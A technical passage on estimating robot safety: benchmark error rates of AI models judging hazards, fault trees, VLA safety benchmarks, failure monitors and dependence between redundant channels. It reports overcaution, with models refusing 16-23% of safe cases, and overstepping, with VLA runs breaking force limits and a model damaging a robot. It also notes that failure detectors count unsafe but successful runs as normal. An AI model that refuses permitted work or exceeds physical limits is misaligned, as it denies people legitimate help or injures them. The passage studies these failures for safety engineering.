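GPT-4 is old by now, and newer models recognise most hazards. *CAPSafe* (2026) reports how often several models correctly judge safe and unsafe cases. The complements of those figures are the error rates:

| Model | Unsafe cases judged safe | Safe cases judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 22.7% |

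Of these three, Gemini 3 Pro let through the fewest unsafe cases but also blocked the most safe ones. Needless refusals, like false stops, tempt people to bypass a check.

AI models seem to recognise hazards in written descriptions more reliably than they judge whether an action is safe or respect a robot's physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark based partly on reports by American emergency departments. Given short written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely type of injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging whether a proposed action was safe was 74%. In another test, the models saw 164 images along with a physical limit of the robot, such as a payload of 10 kilograms, and had to point to objects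 the robot could handle. Depending on the model, they pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

The last test used 287 generated video clips in which a situation turns dangerous. The model had to identify the last moment at which a robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of clips. The score treats early and late answers alike, although intervening early causes at most an unnecessary stop, while intervening late fails to prevent the injury. Jindal and colleagues also removed written scenarios and clips if the raters disagreed too much about them, so these scores describe performance on fairly clear-cut hazards.

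Google DeepMind has since added a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that covers the failure to stop and ask. It measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to the software that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Parada calls the company's new planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, its safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and noticing people nearby. Its timing is still coarse. When finding the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it has a mean error of 0.96 seconds, in which a walking person covers 1.5 metres (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

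None of this is a safety rating. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour but does not certify the system around the model. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

### From a score per task to a rate per hour

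To turn a benchmark's error rate into dangerous failures per hour, an engineer has to multiply that rate by the number of hazardous cases the robot meets per hour. If the fetching robot receives 20 requests an hour and one in 1,000 is hazardous (both figures are invented), it meets 0.02 hazardous requests an hour.

| Result | Failures per hazardous case | Failures per hour | Multiple of the PL d limit ($10^{-6}$) |
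|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro judges an unsafe case safe (*CAPSafe*) | 0.008 | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges an unsafe case safe (*CAPSafe*) | 0.036 | $7.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 720 |
| Best model points at a forbidden object (Jindal and colleagues) | 0.386 | $7.7 \times 10^{-3}$ | 7,700 |
| Most cautious GPT-4 agent does not refuse an explicit hazardous task (Yin and colleagues) | 0.90 | $1.8 \times 10^{-2}$ | 18,000 |

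The scores miss PL d by two to four orders of magnitude, and even the best falls just outside PL a, the lowest grade. To meet PL d, the planner would have to fail on fewer than one in 20,000 hazardous requests. But the gap depends heavily on the invented figures. If one request in ten were hazardous, the gap would grow by two orders of magnitude, and if one in a million were, Gemini 3 Pro's score would meet PL d.

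The mix of hazardous cases matters as well as their number, as it did for the person detector. In simplified form, the failure rate in operation that Burton defines in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i P(i)\,f(i)$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability that situation $i$ occurs in use, and $f(i)$ is 1 if the module fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark score gives every test case the same weight. If the planner fails only on knives, and knives make up a tenth of the test cases but half of the hazardous requests in the workshop, the score understates the failure rate by a factor of five. Burton notes that nobody can fully characterise $P(i)$ for a complex environment.

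A bad plan doesn't always hurt someone, since the scanner may stop the robot or the technician may step back. To estimate how often bad plans lead to injury, an engineer has to follow the error through the rest of the system.

### How errors travel

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot as a loop. The robot uses a request and sensor data to describe the scene, then makes a plan and acts on it, and its sensors observe the changed world. A module can therefore do its own job correctly and still pass on an error from upstream. If the detector misses a person crouching behind a trolley, the planner will correctly choose the shortest route through what looks like an empty aisle. An engineer who counts planner errors in the logs will miss this failure, because the plan was sensible for the scene the planner was given.

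To find where an error began, engineers have to compare each module's output with the correct output at that stage. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark that does this by scoring perception, planning and execution separately.

Errors also travel from the planner back to the detector. The planner determines where the robot goes, and so what the cameras see. It might route the robot down an aisle with low sun at the end, or have the arm carry a large box in front of the lens. A new version of the planner can therefore change the miss rate of an unchanged detector.

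Delays also accumulate along the chain, by more than the sum of the processing times. In an invented example, three modules each start a new cycle every 100 milliseconds and need 80 milliseconds to finish, so processing takes 240 milliseconds in total. But a person can step out just after the first module has started a cycle, and each result can arrive just after the next module has started one. In the worst case, this adds almost 100 milliseconds of waiting per module, for a total delay of almost 540 milliseconds. A walking person covers about 0.86 metres in that time, compared with 0.38 metres during the processing alone.

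A slow language model matters less if it only makes plans. Song and colleagues point out that the delay then mainly affects decisions and replanning, while the control loop that moves the arm runs at its own rate. The delay matters more if the decision module waits for the model to judge whether the technician has a firm hold on the wrench, because an answer that takes two seconds describes her grip as it was two seconds earlier.

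### A fault tree for a person in the aisle

A fault tree has the accident at the top and its causes below. An OR gate joins causes any one of which can produce the event above, like failures in a series chain. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce it, like failures of parallel channels.

In this example, the accident is the robot driving into someone who steps out from between two racks. An AND gate joins the two failures required for it: the camera path doesn't slow the robot, and the scanner doesn't stop it in time. The camera path's failure has an OR gate under it, because a miss by the detector, a wrong forecast by the predictor or an error in the decision module would each be enough to cause it. All figures in this example are invented.

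On most trips, the planner sends the robot down a wide aisle, where the three causes add up to 0.0007 + 0.0002 + 0.0001 = 0.001. On 2% of trips, it picks a narrow aisle because that route is shorter. The racks there block much of the cameras' view. They would also keep setting off the scanner, so the robot switches the scanner to a smaller protective field.

| For each person who steps out | Wide aisle (98% of trips) | Narrow aisle (2% of trips) | Average over all trips |
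|---|---|---|---|
| Camera path does not slow the robot | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 500 |
| Scanner does not stop it in time | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 480 |
| Neither works | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 10,000 |

An engineer who tests the camera path and the scanner separately, over a fair sample of trips, gets correct average failure rates of 1 in 500 and 1 in 480. Multiplying these at the AND gate gives one accident for every 240,000 people who step out, but the true rate is one in 10,000, about 24 times as high. If someone steps out every two hours, the multiplied estimate is $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$ accidents per hour, in the range for PL c, while the true rate is $5 \times 10^{-5}$, in the range for PL a.

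Nearly all of the risk comes from the narrow aisle, but the tree doesn't include the planner's choice of route. The planner didn't fail, since the robot delivered the wrench by the shortest route. If a software update made the planner choose the narrow aisle on 4% of trips, the accident rate would double. Engineers can correct for this by drawing a separate tree for each aisle and weighting the results by how often the robot uses each, but this works only for conditions they have anticipated.

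### Whether errors compound over long tasks

Each step of a long task starts from the result of the step before, so errors can also build up over time. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models are doomed to fail on long outputs for this reason. If each token (the word or word fragment a model produces at one step) has an independent probability $e$ of being wrong, then a text of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens, and it falls exponentially as the text grows.

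Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are such key tokens, they propose

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

with $e_{\text{non}}$ shrinking towards zero as context accumulates. They expect $k$ to grow more slowly than $n$ or even to stop growing, because a long text may rest on a limited number of decisions. They call the model a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

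How much it helps to have few key tokens depends on where the errors fall. If a robot task has 300 decisions, each with a 1% error rate, and any error ruins the task, it succeeds 5% of the time. If only 27 of the decisions matter, at the same error rate, it succeeds 76% of the time. But if the three expected errors all fall on those 27 decisions, each has an error rate of 11%, and the task succeeds 4% of the time. Having few key tokens is only reassuring if the model makes few errors on them, or if their number grows more slowly than the length of the task.

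A robot's camera can show that the gripper isn't holding the wrench, and the planner can then try again, so some errors get repaired. Unlike a wrong sentence, though, a wrench dropped on someone's foot can't be undone. Liu and colleagues also note that a small error in continuous control can change the next observation and grow over a long task. Whether errors are mostly repaired or mostly grow probably differs from robot to robot, and engineers can find out by recording failures against task length rather than extrapolating from short tasks.

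Exponential decay is less alarming to a safety engineer than it sounds, because assuming a constant error rate per step is much like assuming the constant failure rate per hour behind a $PFH_D$. The risk depends on how large the rate is and how many of the errors are dangerous.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Some accidents involve no failed component that engineers could put in a fault tree. ISO 21448, the automotive standard on the safety of the intended functionality, offers one approach to these accidents. Burton explains that the standard uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a limit of a system that works as built. The insufficiency stays hidden until a triggering condition in the input exposes it. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

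Suppose the gripper opens during the wrench handover when the wrist sensor measures a pull of more than 5 newtons. The technician reaches past the robot and her sleeve catches on the wrench. The sensor correctly measures 6 newtons, the gripper opens as specified, and the wrench falls on her foot. The insufficiency is that the gripper can't distinguish a hand from a sleeve by force alone, and the snagged sleeve is the triggering condition. A foreseeable misuse would be technicians learning to save a second by tugging at a tool while the arm is still moving.

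The standard requires a quantitative acceptance criterion, such as at most one dropped tool in 100,000 handovers, and validation targets that support it. A target could set the share of test handovers in which the gripper must hold the tool until a hand has closed around it. The tests would include gloves, loose sleeves and early tugs. If the robot can't meet the target, the designers can add a camera check of the hand or restrict handovers to light tools.

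System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from commands instead of limitations. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it on the premise that many accidents come from poor control rather than from broken parts. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws who controls what, and then asks of each command how it could be unsafe. For the command "open the gripper", the answers might be:

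| How the command can be unsafe | In the handover |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The technician pulls, the gripper stays shut, and she loses her balance |
| The decision module gives it when it is unsafe | The gripper opens while nobody holds the wrench |
| It comes too early or too late | The gripper opens while the arm is still swinging towards her |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The gripper opens halfway, and the wrench hangs from one finger |

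The analyst then looks for ways each of these could happen. The technician might rest a hand on the wrench to steady it while she turns to answer a colleague, expecting the robot to hold on until she takes the tool. The decision module registers the weight of her hand as a pull and opens the gripper. The sensor and software have worked as designed and the technician has acted reasonably, but the robot's rule for when she has taken the tool differs from hers. One remedy is to keep the gripper closed until she has lifted the wrench slightly.

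STPA produces requirements of this kind and can find hazards that a fault tree would leave out. It doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't show that the handover meets a target failure rate per hour.

### One model instead of separate modules

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly. If a VLA replaced the fetching robot's detector, predictor, planner and decision module, the fault tree would no longer have separate entries for them. Liu and colleagues note that such a model may not expose its description of the scene or its plan. An engineer could then measure how often the robot behaves as if nobody were there, but not how often the model misses a person. The brakes, the scanner and the safety controller would still have ratings, but the model would count as a single component. Retraining it for one new tool could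 also change its behaviour towards people.

Developers mostly score these models by whether they complete a task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rechecked simulated runs against limits on how the task was done, such as 200 newtons of contact force or 15 degrees of tilt for a held object. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but each broke a limit in 18% to 28% of its runs. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke one. These are not rates of dangerous failure, because moving an uninvolved object more than 5 millimetres also breaks a limit, and the simulated scenes contained no people. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a frontier model with direct control of a real robot's gripper damaged the hardware so much that the experimenters stopped the tests.

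It is unclear whether better models will be safer without further work. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) treats safety as part of general competence, and found that 12.5% of its strongest model's successful runs were unsafe, against 37.5% of its weakest model's. Fan and colleagues found exceptions, such as GR00T-N1.7, which had a success rate 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's but stayed within the safety limits in 72.0% of runs, against 77.4%. More skilled models probably make fewer clumsy errors, but scoring only task completion doesn't penalize shoving things aside. When Fan and colleagues trained one model further on examples labelled for safety, its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, though about one run in eleven still broke a limit.

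Engineers can also monitor the model while it runs. In *SAFE* (2025), a detector computes a failure score at every step from the run so far and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold set by conformal prediction. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two such detectors and raises an alarm if either fires, which catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. Tests under familiar conditions may overstate how well these detectors work, so *FailureSpot* (2026) tests on tasks that the detector has not seen, and *SAFECAST* (2026) studies changed operating conditions.

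AUROC, the usual summary figure, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so engineers can't derive a miss rate or a rate per hour from it. *FailureSpot* sets its threshold from successful runs, which limits how often the detector interrupts a successful run but not how many failures it misses.

A larger problem is that these detectors learn to detect task failure rather than unsafe behavior. *SAFE* labels a run as failed if the robot did not accomplish its task. A robot that knocks someone's elbow and then delivers the wrench therefore counts as successful, and its run could be included in the examples of normal operation.

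## What independence of failures means, and what a small dependence costs

In the fault tree for the aisle, multiplying two correct failure rates underestimated the risk by a factor of 24, because the camera path and the scanner both performed poorly in the same narrow aisle. Multiplying would have been right if their failures had been independent. Engineers also use "independent" for several weaker conditions.

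### The definition, and what does not establish it

Let $A$ be the event that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $B$ the event that channel B fails on the same demand. A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to work, such as a person stepping out in front of the robot. The failures are independent if

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B)$$

This is the same as $P(B \mid A) = P(B)$, which means that knowing A has failed doesn't change the chance that B fails. The demand comes from the operational profile, so whether two channels fail independently depends on how the robot is used. In a workshop with only wide aisles, the robot's camera path and scanner would fail independently. Adding one narrow aisle makes their failures dependent, even though neither device has changed.

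Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that writers on the subject use "independent" too freely, when only its statistical meaning has a formal definition. Separate hardware, for instance, protects against one computer burning out. But if two computers run the same person detector on the same image, both miss the same crouching figure. If one fails with probability $p$, the probability that both fail is also $p$, instead of the $p^2$ that independence would give. Copies do better when their inputs differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite records of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software and tolerated 82% of software-caused failures. The remaining 18% is still far more than independence would allow.

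Separate development teams don't guarantee independence either. Two teams that never speak to each other can both train their detectors on pictures of people standing upright. Different suppliers may buy the same image sensor or start from the same public dataset. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of language-model agents. Giving the second agent a different model reduced shared failures, but taking that model from another vendor made no consistent further difference.

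A low correlation between the outputs of two detectors is the most misleading of these signs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scenes contain a person, and both detectors miss the same 10 people. Each also raises false alarms in its own random fifth of the empty scenes. The correlation between their outputs is only 0.035, because the unrelated false alarms far outnumber the scenes with people, yet neither detector catches a person the other has missed. Conversely, two good detectors can have highly correlated outputs because both find most of the people, even though their rare misses may be independent.

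### Independent in fog, independent in clear air

Two channels can fail independently under each of several conditions and still fail dependently overall. Suppose a robot crosses a yard where 5% of the demands occur in fog. Its camera and laser scanner have the same miss rates, invented for this example, and their misses are independent within each kind of weather.

| | Clear air (95% of demands) | Fog (5% of demands) | All demands |
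|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 168 |
| Scanner misses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 168 |
| Both miss | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 2,000 |

Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives one joint miss in about 28,000 demands. This underestimates the joint miss rate by a factor of 14, because a camera miss is evidence of fog. Given a camera miss, the probability of fog rises from 5% to 84%, which raises the scanner's chance of missing from 0.6% to 8.4%.

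Statisticians call this conditional independence: $P(A \cap B \mid W) = P(A \mid W)\,P(B \mid W)$ for each kind of weather $W$. Calculating the risk for each condition, as with separate fault trees for the two aisles, works only if the conditions cover everything that makes both channels worse at once. Weather alone may leave out low sun, dirty lenses and dark clothing. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tried to remove the dependence between two image classifiers by sorting the test images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were, but the failures were still correlated within every group.

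### What a small correlation costs

To measure how far two channels are from independence, give each an indicator that equals 1 when the channel fails and 0 when it works. If both fail with probability $p$, each indicator has variance $p(1-p)$, and their correlation is

$$r = \frac{P(A \cap B) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Solving for the joint failure probability gives

$$P(A \cap B) = r\,p(1-p) + p^2 \approx r\,p + p^2$$

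where the approximation holds because $1-p$ is close to 1 for rare failures. With $p = 10^{-4}$, the results are:

| Correlation $r$ | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{-8}$ | 10,000 times |
| 0.01 | about $10^{-6}$ | about 100 times |
| 0.6 | about $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.7 times |

A correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures here about 100 times as frequent as the product of the individual failure probabilities, though most fields would consider it negligible. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations this low are rare in nature. The value of 0.6 is close to what they measured between small image classifiers, even with separate training data and different architectures.

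Dividing the joint probability by $p$ gives the chance that B fails when A has failed, which is $r + p(1-r)$. For rare failures this is roughly $r$, as long as $r$ is much larger than $p$, so even a small correlation matters a lot. With $r = 0.01$, a second channel that works on 9,999 of 10,000 demands in general works on only 99 of 100 demands where the first has failed, and only the latter figure matters for a backup. If each channel fails a tenth as often but the correlation stays the same, joint failures become only about ten times rarer, whereas independent channels would make them 100 times rarer. To get the full benefit of multiplying the two failure probabilities, $r$ has to be no larger than about $p$.

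### Why separately developed versions tend to fail together

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why engineers should not expect such versions to fail independently, even if the teams have no contact.

Their model starts from all the programs that developers might write to one specification. For each input $x$, the difficulty $\theta(x)$ is the proportion of these programs that fail on it. Now pick two programs at random. On a given input, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$, because the two picks are independent. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

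$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $p = E[\theta]$ is the failure probability of an average version. A variance can't be negative, so on average the versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail independently only if practically every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee stress that the independence in their model describes how the versions are chosen and says nothing about how they fail.

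In the yard example, suppose two detectors are drawn from a population for which the difficulty is 0.001 in clear air and 0.1 in fog. The average difficulty is 0.00595, its square is $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and the variance is $4.7 \times 10^{-4}$. The probability that both detectors fail is the sum of the square and the variance, $5.0 \times 10^{-4}$, or one in 2,000 as before, and nearly all of it comes from the variance. The average difficulty doesn't determine whether failures are independent. If every input caused exactly 30% of the versions to fail, the versions would be poor, but their failures would be independent.

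Even variation in difficulty that looks small can make joint failures much more likely. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulties, so they assumed a distribution in which no version fails on about 99% of inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. An average version then fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. For a pair, the formula gives a joint failure probability of $6 \times 10^{-6}$, about 145 times the $p^2$ expected under independence. A majority vote among five versions lowers the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, whereas independence would predict a drop of more than five orders. Getting below $10^{-9}$ takes seventeen versions, instead of the five needed under independence.

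Adding versions can make a voting system less reliable. When more than half of the population of versions would fail on an input, a larger panel is more likely to contain a wrong majority. Because of such inputs, the failure probability has a lower limit that adding more versions cannot reduce.

The model describes averages over all the pairs that might have been built. Two particular versions may fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together, which is better than independence. An engineer has one particular pair and can't use the model to find out whether it fails together more or less often than average. But the average pair falls short of independence, which suggests that a claim of independence needs evidence from the particular pair.

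### Channels that find different things difficult

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, since what is hard for one may be easy for the other. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

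With a single method, the covariance is the variance from Eckhardt and Lee's formula, but with two methods it can be smaller, and even zero or negative. A negative covariance means the channels fail together less often than if they were independent.

Suppose half of the demands on a robot occur at night and half on hot afternoons. An ordinary camera works poorly in the dark, and a thermal camera does too when the background is as warm as a person. Suppose also that all failures are independent within each situation.

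| | Night | Hot afternoon | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera misses | 2% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| Thermal camera misses | 0.1% | 2% | 1.05% |
| Two ordinary cameras both miss | 0.04% | 0.0001% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Ordinary and thermal camera both miss | 0.002% | 0.002% | 1 in 50,000 |

If the cameras failed independently over all demands, both cameras in a pair would miss on about one demand in 9,000. The covariance of their misses is $+9 \times 10^{-5}$ for the two ordinary cameras and $-9 \times 10^{-5}$ for the mixed pair. Both cameras in the mixed pair therefore miss together about a tenth as often as the two ordinary cameras do, although all the cameras have the same overall miss rate.

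One shared difficulty can undo this advantage. If steam fills the room on 1% of demands and each camera then misses half of the people, the mixed pair misses about one person in 400, which is 11 times the product of the two cameras' new average miss rates. Choosing different kinds of sensor is a good way to look for a negative covariance, but engineers also need to search for situations in which both sensors perform badly.

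You can't calculate the covariance from the two failure rates alone. Littlewood and Rushby (2009) point out in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that even knowing both rates exactly isn't enough to calculate how often the system fails.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

An engineer who refuses to assume anything about dependence can still use the Fréchet bounds. For two channels they are

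$$\max(0,\; p_A + p_B - 1) \;\leq\; P(A \cap B) \;\leq\; \min(p_A, p_B)$$

The upper bound holds because the two channels can't fail together more often than the better one fails. The lower bound is above zero only if the two failure probabilities add up to more than 1, because only then must the failures overlap. For two channels that each fail with probability $10^{-4}$, the probability that both fail can be anything from 0 to $10^{-4}$, so the second channel could be a perfect backup or completely useless. The bounds therefore can't be used to show that the pair meets a safety target unless the better channel meets it alone.

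Series chains fare better. If $m$ components work with probabilities $s_1, \dots, s_m$, then

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_i s_i - (m-1)\Big) \;\leq\; P(\text{all work}) \;\leq\; \min_i s_i$$

For the five components that deliver the wrench, this gives a range from 0.944 to 0.97, which includes the 0.945 obtained by multiplication. The range is narrow because the components are reliable. As Bhardwaj and colleagues note, the lower bound for $m$ components is zero whenever their average reliability is at most $1 - 1/m$. Four components that each work 75% of the time would all work together 32% of the time if they were independent, but without that assumption the lower bound is zero.

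Recording how often components fail together narrows the range of possible values for the system's reliability. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four agents that used the same language model on 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. The success rates of single agents and pairs limit this figure to between 50.8% and 55.7%, and adding the rates for groups of three limits it to between 52.7% and 53.4%. These ranges treat the measured rates as exact. Allowing for sampling error lowers the guaranteed minimum to 24.6% using pairs and 41.2% using groups of three.

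Filling the gap with a standard model of dependence fitted to the data can be worse than accepting a wide range. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components whose individual and pairwise success rates fitted such a model perfectly, but all three worked together 33.0% of the time, not the 39.2% that the model implied. They then used the model to calculate lower limits on this rate, which should have held in 95% of repetitions. The limits held in 36% of repetitions with 250 test cases and in 1% with 2,000, because more data made the estimate more precise without correcting the model's error.

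### Harmful in parallel, helpful in series

Dependence isn't always bad. For two components with failure probability $p$, the chance that at least one fails is

$$P(A \cup B) = 2p - P(A \cap B)$$

Any increase in joint failures therefore makes a parallel arrangement worse and a series arrangement better by the same amount.

If two parallel detectors each miss one person in 100, both miss one person in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but about one in 200 if the correlation is 0.5. If a delivery needs both an arm and a gripper, and each fails in one delivery out of 100, then 1.99% of deliveries fail if the failures are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, only about 1.5% fail, because the arm and gripper fail on the same delivery more often.

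If either of two detectors can stop the robot, the pair is in parallel for missed people, since both must miss the person, but in series for false alarms, since one false alarm is enough to stop the robot needlessly. Ideally, the detectors' misses would be independent and their false alarms strongly dependent. Shared training data may well make both kinds of error dependent.

In two-out-of-three voting, dependence between components can raise or lower the system's failure rate, depending on how often each component fails. If three detectors each miss one person in 100, complete dependence raises the majority's miss rate from about one in 3,400 to one in 100. In a scene so hard that each detector misses with probability 0.6, complete dependence lowers the majority's miss rate from 0.65 to 0.6. Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With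 Dependent Components*, also found mixed effects when they simulated how long such systems last. In one of their models, dependence lengthened a two-out-of-three system's average time to failure but shortened the most common time, and in another it did the reverse.

### Which figure to report

Researchers measure dependence in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two pairs of channels looks safer. Besides the correlation, they often report the share of joint failures, the number of cases where both channels fail divided by the number where at least one does. The odds ratio divides the odds that channel B fails when channel A has failed by the odds that B fails when A has worked. It equals 1 when failures are independent.

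When two channels fail at different rates, neither the correlation nor the share of failures that are joint can reach 1. Suppose a camera path misses one person in 1,000, a scanner misses one in 10,000, and the camera path also misses everyone the scanner misses. Adding the camera path to the scanner prevents no misses, yet the correlation is only 0.32 and the share of joint failures only 10%, because the camera path fails alone so often. The odds ratio is infinite, which correctly indicates complete dependence.

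Bhardwaj and colleagues found this distortion in real data. They paired an agent with a second agent running a different language model, from the same vendor or another, and gave each pair 6,000 tasks.

| | Second model from the same vendor | Second model from another vendor |
|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Correlation | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Share of joint failures | 74% | 79% |
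| Odds ratio | about 130 | about 107 |

By the first two measures of dependence, the agents failed together more after the switch to another vendor. But the same-vendor model was weaker and failed alone on 757 tasks, compared with 225 for its replacement, which lowered both measures before the switch. The odds ratio suggests that the switch reduced dependence, though the difference is too small to be statistically clear. A difference in failure rates doesn't distort the odds ratio in this way, because scaling the rows or columns of the outcome table leaves it unchanged.

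The odds ratio has drawbacks too. It is unstable when one of the counts is close to zero, and it doesn't show how many failures the second channel lets through. A given value of any of these measures also means something different when failures are rare. Two channels with $p = 10^{-4}$ and a correlation of 0.01 have a joint-failure share of 0.5% and an odds ratio of about 103, so the same pair can look almost independent or strongly dependent, depending on the measure.

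A safety calculation needs the joint failure probability, which readers can't calculate from any of these figures without the failure rates. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing how often both channels failed, only the first failed, only the second failed, and neither failed. Readers can calculate any of the measures from those four counts.

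## Common-cause failure and how safety industries look for it

Good redundant channels rarely fail together, so engineers can seldom observe enough joint failures to estimate their rate directly. Industries that depend on redundancy instead look for causes that could disable several channels at once, and some then estimate how often those causes occur.

### Shared causes, cascades and single points of failure

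A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause. If the fetching robot's camera computer and laser scanner sit in the same unventilated compartment, one hot afternoon can stop both. The cause can also be a mistake made years earlier. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers, gives the example of a programming error in identical software running in both channels.

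A cascading failure starts in one channel and spreads to another. For example, the camera computer might short-circuit and lower the voltage of the power supply it shares with the scanner. A single point of failure is a component that every channel needs, such as the brake that both sensing paths use. These failures need different remedies. Ventilation prevents the overheating, and a separate power supply keeps the short circuit from affecting the scanner, but neither helps if the only brake fails.

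Sources classify these failures differently. Yellman (1998), in *Redundancy Killers*, sorts pairs of failures into those that are unrelated, those that cascade and those with a common external cause, while Julitz and colleagues count cascading failures as a kind of common-cause failure. Aviation engineers often say "common mode failure" instead. Covering all the cases matters more than the labels, because an analyst who looks only for outside events such as heat will overlook the power supply.

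Failures with a shared cause can also go undetected. Many two-channel designs detect faults by comparing the channels, which does not work if both have failed in the same way. Hauke and colleagues point out that a test is effective only if the unit running it is suitably independent of the unit under test.

### The beta-factor model

The usual way to put a number on shared causes is the beta factor, $\beta$, the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures assumed to strike the other channel too. If each channel fails dangerously at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the model splits this into a shared rate $\beta\lambda$ and a separate rate $(1-\beta)\lambda$. Suppose either of two channels can stop the robot, and staff test both every $T$ hours and repair whatever they find. The pair then loses its safety function at an average rate of about

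$$PFH_D \approx \beta\lambda + \big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2\,T$$

The first term is the rate at which a shared cause disables both channels at once. The second is the rate at which both channels fail separately between the same two tests. Each channel does so with probability $(1-\beta)\lambda T$, so the probability that both do is $((1-\beta)\lambda T)^2$, and dividing by $T$ gives a rate per hour.

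For example, two channels might each have $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and one test a year, so that $T$ is 8,760 hours. The shared term is then $10^{-7}$ and the coincidence term is about $7 \times 10^{-9}$, so shared causes account for 93% of the total. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Design | Shared failures per hour | Coincidences per hour | Total |
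|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $7.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.07 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Monthly tests | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Separate failures ten times rarer | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $7.1 \times 10^{-11}$ | $1.00 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $\beta$ of 0.02 | $2.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| No shared causes | 0 | $8.8 \times 10^{-9}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{-9}$ |

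Monthly tests and longer-lasting parts barely change the total, which stays at or just above the upper edge of PL e. A third channel wouldn't help either, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. Only a smaller $\beta$ makes much difference. (Monthly tests are still worthwhile, because they shorten the time the robot runs unprotected after a shared failure.)

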